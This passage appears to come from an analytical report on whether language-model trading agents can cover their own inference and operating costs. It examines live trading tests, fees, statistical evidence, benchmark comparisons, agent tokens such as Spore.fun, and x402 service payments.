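| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | Third, with between +2.14% and +3.81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 of 8 attempts | +2.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | −11.75% |

The table doesn't support LI.FI's conclusion that the agents that traded least did best, or its description of the relationship as almost perfect. Grok traded the least but came third, and MiniMax earned more than GPT despite completing more trades. Only Claude, which traded heavily and lost heavily, fits the pattern well.

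MiniMax tried to sell its ether dozens of times while the price rose, but technical faults blocked nearly every attempt, so it is a poor example of patience. It would probably have earned less without those faults.

Claude's loss looks like the result of excessive trading. Its account stood at $1,034 on the third day, and over the next four days it repeatedly swapped between ether, AAVE, PEPE and other tokens. LI.FI doesn't give Claude's trading costs, but MiniMax's log records a swap of $1,031 of ether for $1,019.70 of USDC, a loss of 1.1%. If Claude's trades averaged $350, like the two quoted in its log, then 38 of them moved $13,300. A cost of 1% would come to $133, slightly more than the $117.50 that Claude lost.

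LI.FI's write-up also promotes its own trading service, and its figures don't always match. Gemini's sale of ether on the fourth day appears as a gain of 4.86% in the text and 1.7% in the quoted log. The small profits came from five accounts in one week when the price of ether was rising, so they are weak evidence of what these agents would earn over a year.

### DX Terminal Pro

By far the largest test took place on Base in February and March 2026. DXRG (2026), the lab that organised it, announced at the launch that more than 1,500 traders had deposited $6.1 million. The test eventually had 3,505 funded accounts, or vaults, according to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, a paper by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), who ran the project.

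For 21 days, agents traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens that people buy mainly because they expect others to buy them. Owners set five sliders, such as risk appetite and trade size, and could add instructions in plain language, but they could not choose trades. The same Qwen model ran every vault and decided 12 to 15 times an hour whether to buy, sell or do nothing. From time to time the organisers eliminated the least valuable token and compensated its holders. Every swap cost 2.3%, about fifty times the fee assumed for Hyperliquid.

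Barton and colleagues report in their later paper that the median vault ended with 0.492 times its deposit and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Together, owners withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ether they had deposited, or 92%. This figure is much higher than the median because it gives more weight to large vaults and because owners could withdraw ether that their agents had never spent.

Unless small vaults traded far more than large ones, most of the typical loss must have come from tokens that fell in price. If ether was worth about $2,000, deposits came to roughly $10 million. The total trading volume was $20 million, enough for the average vault to make one round trip, buying and then selling with its whole deposit. At 2.3% a trade, fees on that volume would be about $460,000, less than 5% of deposits. Fees alone could have caused a loss this large in a vault that traded much more often.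 Each round trip leaves 95.5% of the money if the price stays the same, so 15 of them would leave half.

The agents also tended to buy together. On the third day, 1,544 vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents did not communicate, but they ran the same model on the same market data. Each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent and raised the price that agent had to pay. The agents also sold in waves. In one wave, 438 sales came a median of 9.5 seconds apart.

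Before the launch, the builders found that the 2.3% fee was the main reason in 32.5% of the cases where an agent did nothing. They treated this as a fault, called it "fee paralysis", and rewrote the prompt until the share fell below 10%. Given how the median vault fared, the original agents may often have been right not to trade, and keeping some of that reluctance might have helped.

Results varied with the controls owners used. Among 87 owners who used the sliders and strategy settings but never the chat, 41% closed in profit. Barton and colleagues point out that owners weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so those who used the sliders may simply have been better traders.

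### The successor on Hyperliquid

From June 2026, the same lab ran several hundred agents on Hyperliquid with much lower fees. Most of them traded $10,000 of pretend money at live prices, and a few used real money. Between 8 June and 26 July the agents lost $217,000, including fees of 0.055% per side. Without fees they would still have lost $148,000, so about two thirds of the loss came from the trades themselves. The losses would probably have been larger if all the agents had used real money, because the pretend accounts paid no funding and always traded at the quoted price.

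Barton and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the size of positions. The agents' median leverage was five times in both calm and volatile markets. Liquidations ended only 3.2% of positions but caused 74% of the gross losses. Asking the model to calculate how far the price could fall before liquidation didn't help. Agents that stated this distance chose the same leverage as the others, and 5.8% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% for the rest.

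The agents were also bad at keeping gains. Within a day of opening, 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point, but nearly half of those closed at a loss. A fixed rule that sold after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position. None of the 16 exit rules that the researchers tried made the agents profitable.

### What the models would have cost to run

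None of the trading accounts in these tests appears to have paid for inference. DXRG ran the model for all the vaults, and Nof1 and LI.FI mention only trading costs. The table estimates what inference would have cost each agent at late-2026 list prices.

| Test | Decisions per agent | With GPT-6 Luna | With Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | 11,500 | $15 | $1,224 |
| LI.FI | 336 | $2.44 | $195 |
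| DX Terminal Pro, longest-running agents | 6,000 | $8 | $638 |

DX Terminal Pro used 70 billion tokens for 7.5 million decisions, or about 9,300 tokens per decision, and the estimate assumes that 1,000 of these were output. Alpha Arena's agents also made one call per decision, so the estimate uses the same token count for each of theirs. The number of their decisions is estimated from the rate of calls during the bitcoin trade, which was 443 in 15 hours and 44 minutes. LI.FI's agents used tools, so the estimate treats each of their decisions as one wake cycle in the earlier example.

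On these assumptions, Qwen's gain of $2,232 in Season 1 would have paid for either model, but DeepSeek's $489 would have covered only Luna. MiniMax's $38 and GPT's $21 in LI.FI's test would also have covered only Luna. A cheaper model would only have reduced the deficit for the accounts that lost money.

The actual bills might be several times higher. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations, they paid an average of 2 cents per decision with a Qwen model and 49 cents with Claude Fable 5. At 49 cents per decision, a season of Alpha Arena would cost over $5,600, more than half the starting money.

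An agent can save most of this by calling the model less often. In *AGENTICAITA* (Letteri, 2026), ordinary code checked prices every minute and started the model only after an unusually large move. This took 157 runs in five days, whereas Alpha Arena's schedule would have taken about 3,400. The system placed no real orders, so its profitability is untested.

### Do humans trade better than agents?

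DWF Ventures, the investment arm of a cryptocurrency trading firm, claims in its report *Will Agents take over DeFi?* that agents do better than humans at narrow tasks such as finding the best yield, but worse at open-ended trading. This claim is widely repeated. In DWF Labs' own copy of the report, the part about trading is based on a contest that Trade.xyz held between humans and agents. Each account started with $10,000 and traded tokenised stocks, with no limits on leverage or on the number of trades.

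Noda, in *AI Agents Now Run 19% of DeFi Volume*, a blockchain company's blog post, generalises from this contest, saying that agents lose to humans "by a factor of five". According to the same post, however, the figure compares only the best human with the best agent in that contest. With unlimited leverage, the winner is often someone who took a huge risk that succeeded. The best result in a group also tends to rise with the number of entrants, so a contest with many humans and few agents would favour a human winner even if the two groups traded equally well.

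The claim about yield has a similar weakness. Noda cites a 15% return on USDC from one of Giza's agents, but part of that return came from extra tokens that protocols give depositors to attract them. A person who deposited in the same pools would have received those tokens too. The 19% in Noda's title also covers more than it seems to, because DWF's figure combines AI agents with all other automated activity.

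A comparison of DXRG's agents with other accounts on the Hyperliquid exchange gives better evidence for the trading half of the claim, because it covers thousands of accounts instead of two winners. Over four days in August 2026, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, while a sample of human-sized accounts made money on 50%. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the other accounts were in profit. However, the agents all came from one lab, and most ran on a single Qwen model. The researchers also drew the other accounts from the exchange's leaderboard, which may leave out many of its worst traders.

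### Small stakes on Polymarket

Stories also circulate about bots that turn a few dollars into thousands on Polymarket and then pay for themselves. Trades there are public, so a builder who names the wallet can prove that it made money. The trading record doesn't show whether a language model chose the trades, what the model cost, or how many other wallets the same person tried first. No published wallet record appears to link such a win to an agent that then covered its own running costs.

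Some wins of this kind will happen by luck. An agent that bets everything on each of five fair coin tosses has a 1 in 32 chance of winning them all, which would turn $50 into $1,600. If 1,000 people each start such an agent, about 31 will end up with $1,600 and a genuine wallet record to show for it, while the other 969 will lose their $50 and have little reason to post about it.

Copying a wallet with a good record is not a safe way to earn an income either. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) selected Polymarket wallets that looked skilled and copied their trades with real money from 13 to 24 October 2026. The 18 trades in its matched sample lost $3.19 in total. The test was too small to show that copying fails, but it doesn't support stories of profitable trading. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, by magis, followed several publicised trading bots, including some on prediction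 markets, and found their results "indistinguishable from random".

### Why better models may not raise incomes

Most of the models in these contests are now out of date, and some newer ones may make money. But a trader's income depends on being better than the other traders, who can upgrade too. Every perpetual future has a buyer and a seller, and before fees one side gains exactly what the other loses. If all the traders switch to a better model, as a group they still lose what they pay in fees.

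*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which three AI traders each received part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question, then traded shares in the answer on a small prediction market. To do well, a trader had to work out from price changes what the others knew. Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026, using eight models and four levels of difficulty.

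Models that scored higher on a general index of AI ability earned more. But an agent's profit fell as the average ability of its group rose. An agent can therefore expect to gain if it alone upgrades its model, but it may gain nothing if the whole group upgrades.

In this experiment the traders could have made money together, because an automated market maker took the other side of every trade. It used a formula under which their combined profit is:

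b × ln(final price of the correct answer / starting price)

The constant *b* sets the size of the market. If the correct answer's price starts at 0.50 and ends at 0.91, the traders share a profit of 0.60*b*. If it ends at 0.01, they share a loss of 3.91*b*, which is more than the profit from six markets that end at 0.91. The median market ended at 0.91, but some ended with a high price on the wrong answer, and traders lost money on average.

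In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models found the right answer more often than the older models at the three easier levels. At the hardest level they did no better, but their markets tended to stay near 0.5 instead of settling on the wrong answer. That would have reduced the largest losses without producing much profit.

An agent may earn more in markets with human traders, because it can profit from people who trade badly. Galanis cites research in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2–4% a year more than funds that did not. The adopters already had data, capital and staff, and their advantage could shrink as more funds adopt the technology.

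## Whether a model's decisions earn more than they cost

A trading agent can cover all its bills and still leave its owner poorer than no agent at all, because the assets it trades may have risen anyway. The model is worth paying for only if it passes a stricter test:

Profit with the model − profit without it > extra cost that the model causes

Both profits are for the same capital over the same period, after trading fees. The profit without the model can come from a passive benchmark, such as holding or lending the assets, or from a fixed trading rule. AURA's lending would fail this test even with enough capital to cover its costs, and a trading agent can fail it while making much larger profits.

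### A profitable agent that fails

Suppose an owner gives an agent $5,000 in ether and $5,000 in USDC for three months, and ether rises by 20%. The agent moves money between the two and gains $1,100. Running it on GPT-6 Luna costs $128 for the quarter, based on the $510 a year worked out earlier, so the gain is more than eight times the operating cost.

An owner who kept the ether and lent the USDC at 4% would have made $1,000 on the ether and $50 in interest, or $1,050 in total. The model added another $50 but cost $128, so the owner ended up $78 worse off.

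In a falling market, an agent can be worth running without being self-funding. If ether had dropped by 20%, the passive owner would have lost $950. An agent that sold some ether early and lost only $700 would have added $250, nearly twice its cost. It would pass the test, but its revenue would be negative, so its owner would have to cover its costs to keep it running.

The result also depends on what the agent is compared with. A fixed trading rule needs a server, as the agent does, but holding ether doesn't. Compared with a rule, the model's only extra costs are inference and web searches, about $38 a quarter. If the rule had also made $1,050, the agent would have beaten it by $12 after those costs. A builder who picks the benchmark after seeing the results can often find one that the agent beats.

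The benchmark should also carry similar risk to the model's portfolio. Zhu and Cai describe a study that recorded language models' stock recommendations every day, before the outcomes were known. The models favoured large, fast-growing companies and shares that had recently risen. After adjusting for those preferences, which an investor could follow without a model, the researchers found no statistically significant excess return.

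### Where the profit comes from

In *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test, in which an agent has to earn enough additional profit to justify the cost of its reasoning, tool use, memory retrieval and repeated decisions. They object that most studies report gross profit or a risk-adjusted return, which shows neither where the profit came from nor what the model cost.

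The TradeLens toolkit uses an agent's trading records, software logs and settings to reconstruct its sequence of trades. It links profits and costs to specific evidence in those records and diagnoses why the agent did or didn't pay for itself. It can identify problems such as holding the wrong assets or holding assets at the wrong times.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example kept an average of 60% of its money in ether. An owner who held 60% in ether throughout and lent the rest would have made $1,200 from the ether and $40 from lending, or $1,240 in total.

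| | Profit |
|---|---|
| Half ether, half USDC, no trading | $1,050 |
| Effect of holding more ether | +$190 |
| Effect of moving in and out, including fees | −$140 |
| **Agent's profit** | **$1,100** |

The agent gained $190 from holding more ether but lost most of that through trading. The gain is weak evidence of skill, because the same choice would have lost $210 if ether had fallen by 20%.

Duan and colleagues varied the model, the amount of capital, the trading frequency and the system's architecture. DeepSeek-V3.2 selected assets poorly, while GLM-4.7's timing reduced its profit. Capital, frequency and architecture mattered only because they amplified or weakened the value of the agent's timing. These results suggest that an owner could give a poor selector a fixed list of assets, or make an agent with poor timing trade less often, though some agents would do best not to trade at all.

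*When Agents Trade* (2025) compared agents with buy-and-hold in live markets and found that the choice of agent framework, the software around the model, affected results more than the choice of model. This is compatible with TradeLens's results if frameworks mainly affect the timing of trades.

Software can also influence which assets an agent picks, as it did for the Hyperliquid agents that Barton and colleagues studied. Each agent saw a short list of the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded assets. These assets accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with 8.9% if the agents had chosen at random. Agents picked the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was just off the list, although market conditions for the two were similar. A programmer's choice of list length caused much of this preference, which someone who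 looked only at the trades would attribute to the model.

### Whether more reasoning pays

An owner can also apply the test to a single expense, such as the extra tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, had three inexpensive models rank the same 100 US stocks on 241 trading days in 2024. A fixed procedure bought the ten highest-ranked stocks, bet against the ten lowest, and held each position for five days. Each model worked from price and volume data, from news, and from news without company names, which made nine comparisons. Within each comparison, only the reasoning setting changed, from off or minimal to low.

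None of the nine showed a reliable improvement after trading costs, even though Chen and Wang set a low threshold of 0.25 basis points a day (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), or about 0.6% a year. Any benefit was too small or too erratic to detect. The extra reasoning cost too little to explain this result. With price and volume data, it added 37.5 cents to GPT-5.6 Luna's bill for the year, or 0.04% of even a $1,000 account.

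Chen and Wang then ran the same decisions three times on 48 of the dates. With anonymised news, low reasoning changed GPT's return by +5.8, −6.7 and −2.4 basis points a day. A builder who stopped after the first run would have reported a gain. Low reasoning reduced DeepSeek's return in all three runs, by an average of 9 basis points a day. The study used historical stock prices, not live crypto markets, and provides little evidence about expensive models.

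Barton and colleagues included expensive models when they replayed recorded trading situations. They found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the models' decisions over the period they measured, although some models repeated their choices much more consistently. At one decision an hour, Claude Fable 5 would have cost about $4,100 a year more than Qwen, with no measurable gain.

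Reasoning can help with a narrower job. *Agents Are Not Algorithms* tested agents that had to judge temporary offers, then sell the resulting positions. More reasoning helped them choose between offers, but it also took time, so they were left with unsold positions and tried to accept offers that had expired. The agents became competitive with a fixed algorithm when the model only judged the offers and ordinary code handled the calculations and the selling.

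### Fixed costs and larger accounts

*Agentic Trading*, a survey of the field by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), estimates the yearly model bill by multiplying the number of decisions by the average cost of each, as in the wake-cycle example. The estimate doesn't depend on the size of the account, since a model uses about the same number of tokens to decide whether to buy $100 or $100,000 of ether.

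Dividing the whole operating cost by the agent's capital gives the extra yearly return that its decisions must produce:

| Capital | Luna agent ($510 a year) | Fable agent ($5,530 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 51% | 553% |
| $10,000 | 5.1% | 55% |
| $100,000 | 0.51% | 5.5% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.55% |

Small accounts are common. Zhu and Cai cite figures from the brokerage Robinhood, whose customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for AI agents by July 2026. Those accounts held a little over $100 million in total, or about $1,000 each on average. Few investors beat a benchmark by 51 percentage points a year.

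More capital helps only if the agent's decisions add value. An agent that trails its benchmark by one percentage point a year earns $100 less than the benchmark on $10,000 and $10,000 less on $1 million, before running costs. A builder who blames a small agent's losses on a lack of capital first needs to show that its trades beat the benchmark before inference costs.

Even good decisions become less profitable as trades grow, because large trades move the price. Suppose the Luna agent's decisions add 5% a year before this effect. Once a month it moves all its money into ether and back, through a pool with $100 million of USDC on one side. In a constant-product pool, the average price of a swap is worse by roughly the swap's share of the pool's balance, so a $100,000 swap loses about 0.1%, or $100. If other traders restore the price between swaps, the agent's 24 swaps a year have these results:

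| Capital | Added by decisions | Lost to price impact | Operating cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $500 | −$24 | −$510 | −$34 |
| $50,000 | $2,500 | −$600 | −$510 | +$1,390 |
| $100,000 | $5,000 | −$2,400 | −$510 | +$2,090 |
| $200,000 | $10,000 | −$9,600 | −$510 | −$110 |

A portfolio of $10,000 is too small for the agent to cover its costs, and at $200,000 its trades move prices too much. The gain after price impact peaks at about $2,600, so the Fable agent could not cover its $5,530 in costs at any size unless its decisions were better than Luna's. Splitting trades across pools or trading less often would raise the limit.

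Owners can also reduce the fixed cost. *Trade in Minutes! Rationality-Driven Agentic System for Quantitative Financial Trading* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticises current trading agents for needing continuous inference while they run, and proposes combining an agent's strategic planning with mechanical trading. This could save inference in the same way as having a model write an arbitrage program.

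### How little a short test proves

Nearly all live tests of trading agents have lasted days or weeks, so luck can easily hide the value of a model's decisions. The Sharpe ratio, a common measure of trading performance, helps estimate how long a test needs to be. It is the average return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that return, which measures how widely results vary.

If the yearly excess return averages μ and has a standard deviation of σ, the average over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic:

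t ≈ μ / (σ/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers usually want t to be at least 2, which an agent with no skill would reach by luck about 2% of the time. The Sharpe ratio needed for that depends on the length of the test:

| Length of test | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|
| 7 days (LI.FI) | 14.4 |
| 17 days (Alpha Arena, Season 1) | 9.3 |
| 90 days | 4.0 |
| 1 year | 2.0 |
| 4 years | 1.0 |

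A Sharpe ratio of 1 over many years would be a good result for a professional fund. Proving that an agent was that good would take about four years, and its model would be obsolete by then.

It is easy to get a high Sharpe ratio by luck in a short test. In a seven-day test, an agent with no skill has roughly a one in six chance of an annualised Sharpe ratio above 7. The 3.81% that MiniMax made in LI.FI's test is no stronger evidence of skill. If an account's returns have an annual standard deviation of 60%, which is plausible for one that holds ether, their weekly standard deviation is 8.3%, more than twice MiniMax's gain.

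A full year of results can leave almost as much doubt. The largest improvement from extra reasoning in Chen and Wang's nine comparisons was 6.2 basis points a day, or about 15% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 18% a year to a gain of 49%. Chen and Wang therefore conclude that nobody should pay for extra reasoning on this evidence, though they don't conclude that it has no value.

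An agent can shorten the wait by making many small, independent bets, since its luck then averages out faster. This is one reason an arbitrage bot with thousands of small gains is more convincing than a trader with three large ones. But trades are often less independent than they look. When 1,544 of DXRG's vaults bought FEET within the same hour, they in effect made a single bet. Barton and colleagues allow for this by grouping results by day when they calculate their margins of error.

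Tests on historical prices can cover more time, but Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that most tests of language models that time the market cover short periods and few stocks, which makes the strategies look better than they are. A model may also remember from its training data what happened next. Zhu and Cai report that hiding company names and other obvious clues is not enough to prevent this.

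### The best of several

The 2% chance of reaching t = 2 by luck applies to a single agent chosen before the test. With several agents, the chance that at least one reaches it is:

1 − 0.977^(number of agents)

If the agents' results are independent, the chance that at least one agent with no skill reaches t = 2 by luck is 13% for six agents, just over half for 32, and 90% for 100. With 32 agents, the best one would need t = 3.2 to bring that chance back to about 2%, the level for a single agent. An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would need ten years to reach that.

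Qwen could have won Alpha Arena's first season by chance. The six models' returns averaged −28%, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If six equally skilled models had returns with that average and spread, the best of them would finish at about +16% on average, not far below Qwen's +22%. Qwen may have been the best trader, but the contest can't establish that.

Announcements of results tend to lead with the winner. When the University of Hong Kong published the results of its live test of AI currency traders, the first key finding was that Alibaba's Qwen had made the largest profit. The median entrant's result is a better guide to what an agent is likely to earn.

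A builder can produce the same effect without a contest by trying many versions of one agent. Zhu and Cai list prompts, role descriptions, memory lengths, model versions, random seeds, assets and test periods among the things a builder can vary. Testing ten prompts on four assets makes 40 attempts, and a builder who publishes the best one may not think of the others as entrants.

Searching through subgroups has a similar effect. Barton and colleagues twice found that a particular type of agent was the only profitable one, then retracted both findings after checking which dates the results came from. The best protection is to choose one version, write down how it will trade, and test it on data that wasn't used to choose it.

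### What an account has to disclose

A rising wallet balance is easy to publish and easy to misread. In this invented example, an agent's balance grows by 30% in three months:

| | |
|---|---|
| Opening balance | $2,000 |
| Deposit from the owner | +$500 |
| Realised trading losses | −$100 |
| Unrealised gain on a new token | +$250 |
| Interest | +$10 |
| Bills the agent paid from its wallet | −$60 |
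| **Closing balance** | **$2,600** |

Without the owner's deposit, the gain is $100. The owner also paid $190 for model calls on a personal credit card, which turns the gain into a loss of $90. If nobody will buy the new token, the loss is $340. Lending the original $2,000 at 4% would have earned $20.

An adequate account of an agent's profit therefore lists every deposit from outside and every cost, including those that never pass through the agent's wallet. It separates realised gains, which the agent has made by selling, from unrealised gains, which are calculated from current quoted prices. It states the benchmark used to judge the agent's returns. Zhu and Cai break trading costs down into fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, price impact, delay, financing, and costs specific to the market, such as gas and failed transactions. They treat any item that a study doesn't report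 as unknown, not as zero, which is also the right way to read a builder's blog post.

An assessment of what a model's decisions earn should account for human interventions, because they can explain much of the result. On DXRG's Hyperliquid platform, each step up on an owner's risk slider raised an agent's leverage by about 0.4 times its margin. Barton and colleagues found that one combination of trading style and frequency setting accounted for 11% of positions but 62% of liquidations. If an owner lowers the risk setting before a crash, that is the owner's trading decision, and the model should not be credited with the avoided losses.

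Published research often omits basic information. Zhu and Cai cite an audit that found 19 studies testing trades an agent had chosen. Only one of the 19 stated its transaction costs, two properly separated their training and test periods, and none published enough to rerun the whole experiment. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 30 studies and found their results hard to compare because the studies treated costs, turnover and the timing of trades differently.

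The latest counts look better. In their October 2026 revision, Xia and colleagues cover 80 studies:

| What the study reports | Earlier group (19 studies) | Newer group (61 studies) | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction costs | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| Separate time periods for training and testing | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| How it chose assets or handled failed ones | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| How orders turn into trades | 11 | 36 | 47 |

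The share of studies that report transaction costs appears to have risen from 5% to 75%. Some of that rise may be real progress, but its size is uncertain because Xia and colleagues searched different databases for the older and newer studies and checked the newer ones less thoroughly. Across both groups, 33 of the 80 studies don't state their trading costs. The counts also leave out inference bills, outside deposits and human interventions, which matter most for a self-funding agent.

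Real trading records remain scarce too. *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evidence on how agents carry out orders comes from historical data or dry runs, and that strong models don't reliably trade well in live markets.

Failed runs are probably the least visible cost. Xia and colleagues note that few papers describe abandoned designs, prompts that didn't work, or agents whose performance got worse once they went live. Leaving these out can make self-funding agents look profitable when they lost money overall. If a builder starts ten agents with $100 each and nine run out of money, a post about the survivor's $250 would show a 150% gain, even though the project lost $750.

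## Income from issuing tokens and selling services

An agent whose trades lose money can still cover its running costs if people buy a token issued in its name or pay for its work. Tokens have given a few agents treasuries worth millions of dollars, but most wallets that held those tokens lost money. Paid services give the customer something in return, but a typical seller earns very little.

### How an agent token raises money

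An agent token is separate from the assets the agent manages, and buying one does not necessarily give the holder any claim on them. A new token is usually sold through a launch contract with a *bonding curve*, a formula that raises the price with every token sold and lowers it when holders sell tokens back.

Suppose a project creates 1,000,000 tokens, reserves 200,000 for itself and sells the other 800,000 on this curve:

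Price after n tokens sold = $0.01 + $0.10 × n / 800,000

| Tokens sold | Paid in by buyers | Current price | Price × all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,625 | 2.25 cents | $22,500 |
| 400,000 | $14,000 | 6 cents | $60,000 |
| 800,000 | $48,000 | 11 cents | $110,000 |

The last column shows market capitalisation, the figure projects usually advertise. Here it is more than twice what buyers have paid. Someone who bought the first 100,000 tokens for $1,625 can sell them back at the end for $10,375, and the gain comes from later buyers' money.

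The $48,000 stays in the contract to buy tokens back, so the agent can't spend it. The agent can get money from the launch in two other ways, neither of which depends on how well it trades. One is a fee on each trade in the token. A 1% fee would bring in $480 from the initial sale, almost enough to run the GPT-6 Luna agent from the earlier examples for a year ($510). After that, people would have to trade $51,000 of the token every year for the fees to cover the agent's running costs.

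The other way is to sell the reserved tokens. If the project sold all 200,000 into the curve, it would receive $19,500, which would pay for the Luna agent for 38 years. That would leave $28,500 in the contract for buyers who had paid $48,000, so as a group they would lose the $19,500 that the project gained.

Trading fees count as revenue under the break-even condition, though they dwindle when people lose interest in the token. Selling reserved tokens is closer to a start-up selling shares. It can pay for years of computing, but an agent funded this way still depends on sponsors, with many small ones instead of one large one.

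Virtuals Protocol, a launch platform on the Base network, moves a token from its bonding curve to an ordinary exchange pool when the token reaches a set valuation. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that more than 17,000 agents had launched on the platform by September 2025.

### Spore.fun

Agents in the Spore.fun experiment needed a successful token to survive. The team behind Phala Network, which rents out secure computing, launched the experiment in December 2024. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months through blockchain records, social media posts and interviews with two of its developers.

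Each agent issued a memecoin on the launch site Pump.fun, promoted it on X and paid for its computing from its token treasury. An agent whose token reached a market capitalisation of $500,000 could create child agents, which received modified copies of its settings and launched their own tokens. An agent that did not reach this target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut itself down.

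The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations, with two in the first, then six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running. Its token was valued at $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072. That balance would cover the Luna agent's running costs for more than 200 years, or the Claude Fable agent's for about 20, if the agent could spend it at its quoted value. Hu and Rong don't say which assets were in the wallet or what the agent's computing cost.

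Spore.fun is good evidence that a token can pay for an agent's computing, but it provides little evidence about whether the agents can earn money in any other way. The first two child agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical code and attracted large sums almost as soon as their tokens launched. One developer attributed this to the market being "so hot". Hu and Rong conclude that public attention could matter more to an agent's early prospects than the fitness rules in its code.

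The agents paid for their own computing, but they also needed people to write the patches that kept the family of agents running. Bots called snipers ruined the first child launches by watching the wallets that paid for new launches and buying the cheapest tokens in the same block. The developers responded by spreading the money over seven candidate tokens and keeping the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained, so a later version launched candidates at random and revealed the address only when early purchases looked genuine.

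### Treasuries in profit, holders at a loss

Yu and colleagues compared the profits of agents' treasuries with the profits of people who held the agents' tokens. They started with more than 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects and found 1,035 that presented themselves as DeFi investment agents. Their profit analysis covers 11 projects on Solana with a public treasury address and visible trades, and 925,323 wallets that held the projects' tokens. The 11 projects are not a random sample. The analysis leaves out agents on Virtuals because buyers there must first acquire the platform's token, which makes it hard to tell which agent they were investing in.

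The researchers inferred trades from daily balances. They recorded an increase in a wallet's holding of a token as a purchase and a decrease as a sale, both at that day's median price. They matched each sale with the oldest tokens in the wallet and valued whatever remained at the latest price. For example, a wallet that bought 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $3, then sold 100 at $2, would realise a gain of $100. If the price stayed at $2, it would also have an unrealised loss of $100 on the rest.

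At the end of February 2026 the treasuries were up $34.3 million in total, and token holders were down $191.7 million. The table breaks down the holders' result. Where the paper doesn't give a project's total, the table uses one calculated from the project's average.

| Project | Wallets | Total for holders | Median | Wallets in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z / Eliza | 323,320 | −$4.5m | −$3.93 | 26.1% |
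| Truth Terminal | 287,946 | +$24.1m | −$0.01 | 35.8% |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$8.4m | −$0.19 | 23.7% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$165.8m | −$29.69 | 6.2% |
| Seven others | 81,642 | −$53.9m | −$21.05 to $0 | 4.3% to 27.5% |

Aiccelerate accounts for 86% of the net loss, and a single wallet accounts for $56.7 million of that. The loss may not be real, because the method can't distinguish transfers and airdrops (free distributions of tokens) from purchases. Aiccelerate's token peaked at a market capitalisation of $275 million, so a wallet that was given a fifth of the tokens near the peak would later show a loss of about $55 million, although its owner had paid nothing. The paper doesn't identify the wallet.

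The finding that most holders lost money is more robust, because it doesn't depend on a few huge wallets. About 62% of wallets made a loss and 28% made a profit. The top 1% of winners (2,590 wallets) made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. This implies total gains of about $2.2 billion and total losses of about $2.4 billion, both far larger than the net figure. Holders were once well ahead on paper, but the study gives their peak gain as $3.85 billion in one place and just over $2.4 billion in another, without explaining the difference.

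The tokens fell an average of 93% from their peaks. Solana's own currency, SOL, fell 54% from peak to trough over the study period, so the general decline in crypto prices explains only part of the tokens' drop.

The treasuries' profit is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues describe it as "paper gains", and the treasuries held many small tokens that would be hard to sell at the quoted price. But an unrealised gain can't exceed the value of the assets still held, and they put Eliza's assets at only $138,957 in November 2025, down from a peak of $23 million. Either most of the $34.3 million is realised, or the two figures cover different assets. Some of the gains counted as realised may also come from tokens that a treasury moved elsewhere, since the method treats those transfers as sales.

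The study didn't measure operating costs, so it can't show whether any of these agents funded itself. A $23 million treasury could pay for a language model, but a high token valuation is poor evidence that an agent can cover its running costs. The agent Axelrod's token was worth $22.7 million at its peak, yet its treasury never held more than $2,244, less than half a year's costs for the Fable agent.

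The researchers also could not verify that software made the trades, because blockchain records don't show who approved them. Only three of the ten well-known projects they examined, including the Alpha Arena contest, actively traded pooled funds. The team behind ElizaOS, the software that many of these agents use, told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

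Two of the three authors work at Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency, and the third is affiliated with Ava Labs, a blockchain company. If their employers' interests influenced the paper, they are more likely to have affected its optimistic interpretation, that the market is immature rather than the model flawed, than the holders' losses it reports.

### How large the x402 market is

Agents can also sell data, analysis or other services, as AURA tried to do with its paid questions. Most public figures on this market cover payments over x402, which are visible on the blockchain. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a report for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted about $52.7 million over 198.9 million settlements on three networks since May 2025, or about 26 cents per settlement.

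Much of this payment volume isn't commerce. Hodge removed payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, and was left with $25.62 million. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a lower adjusted total of about $15.0 million since May 2025.

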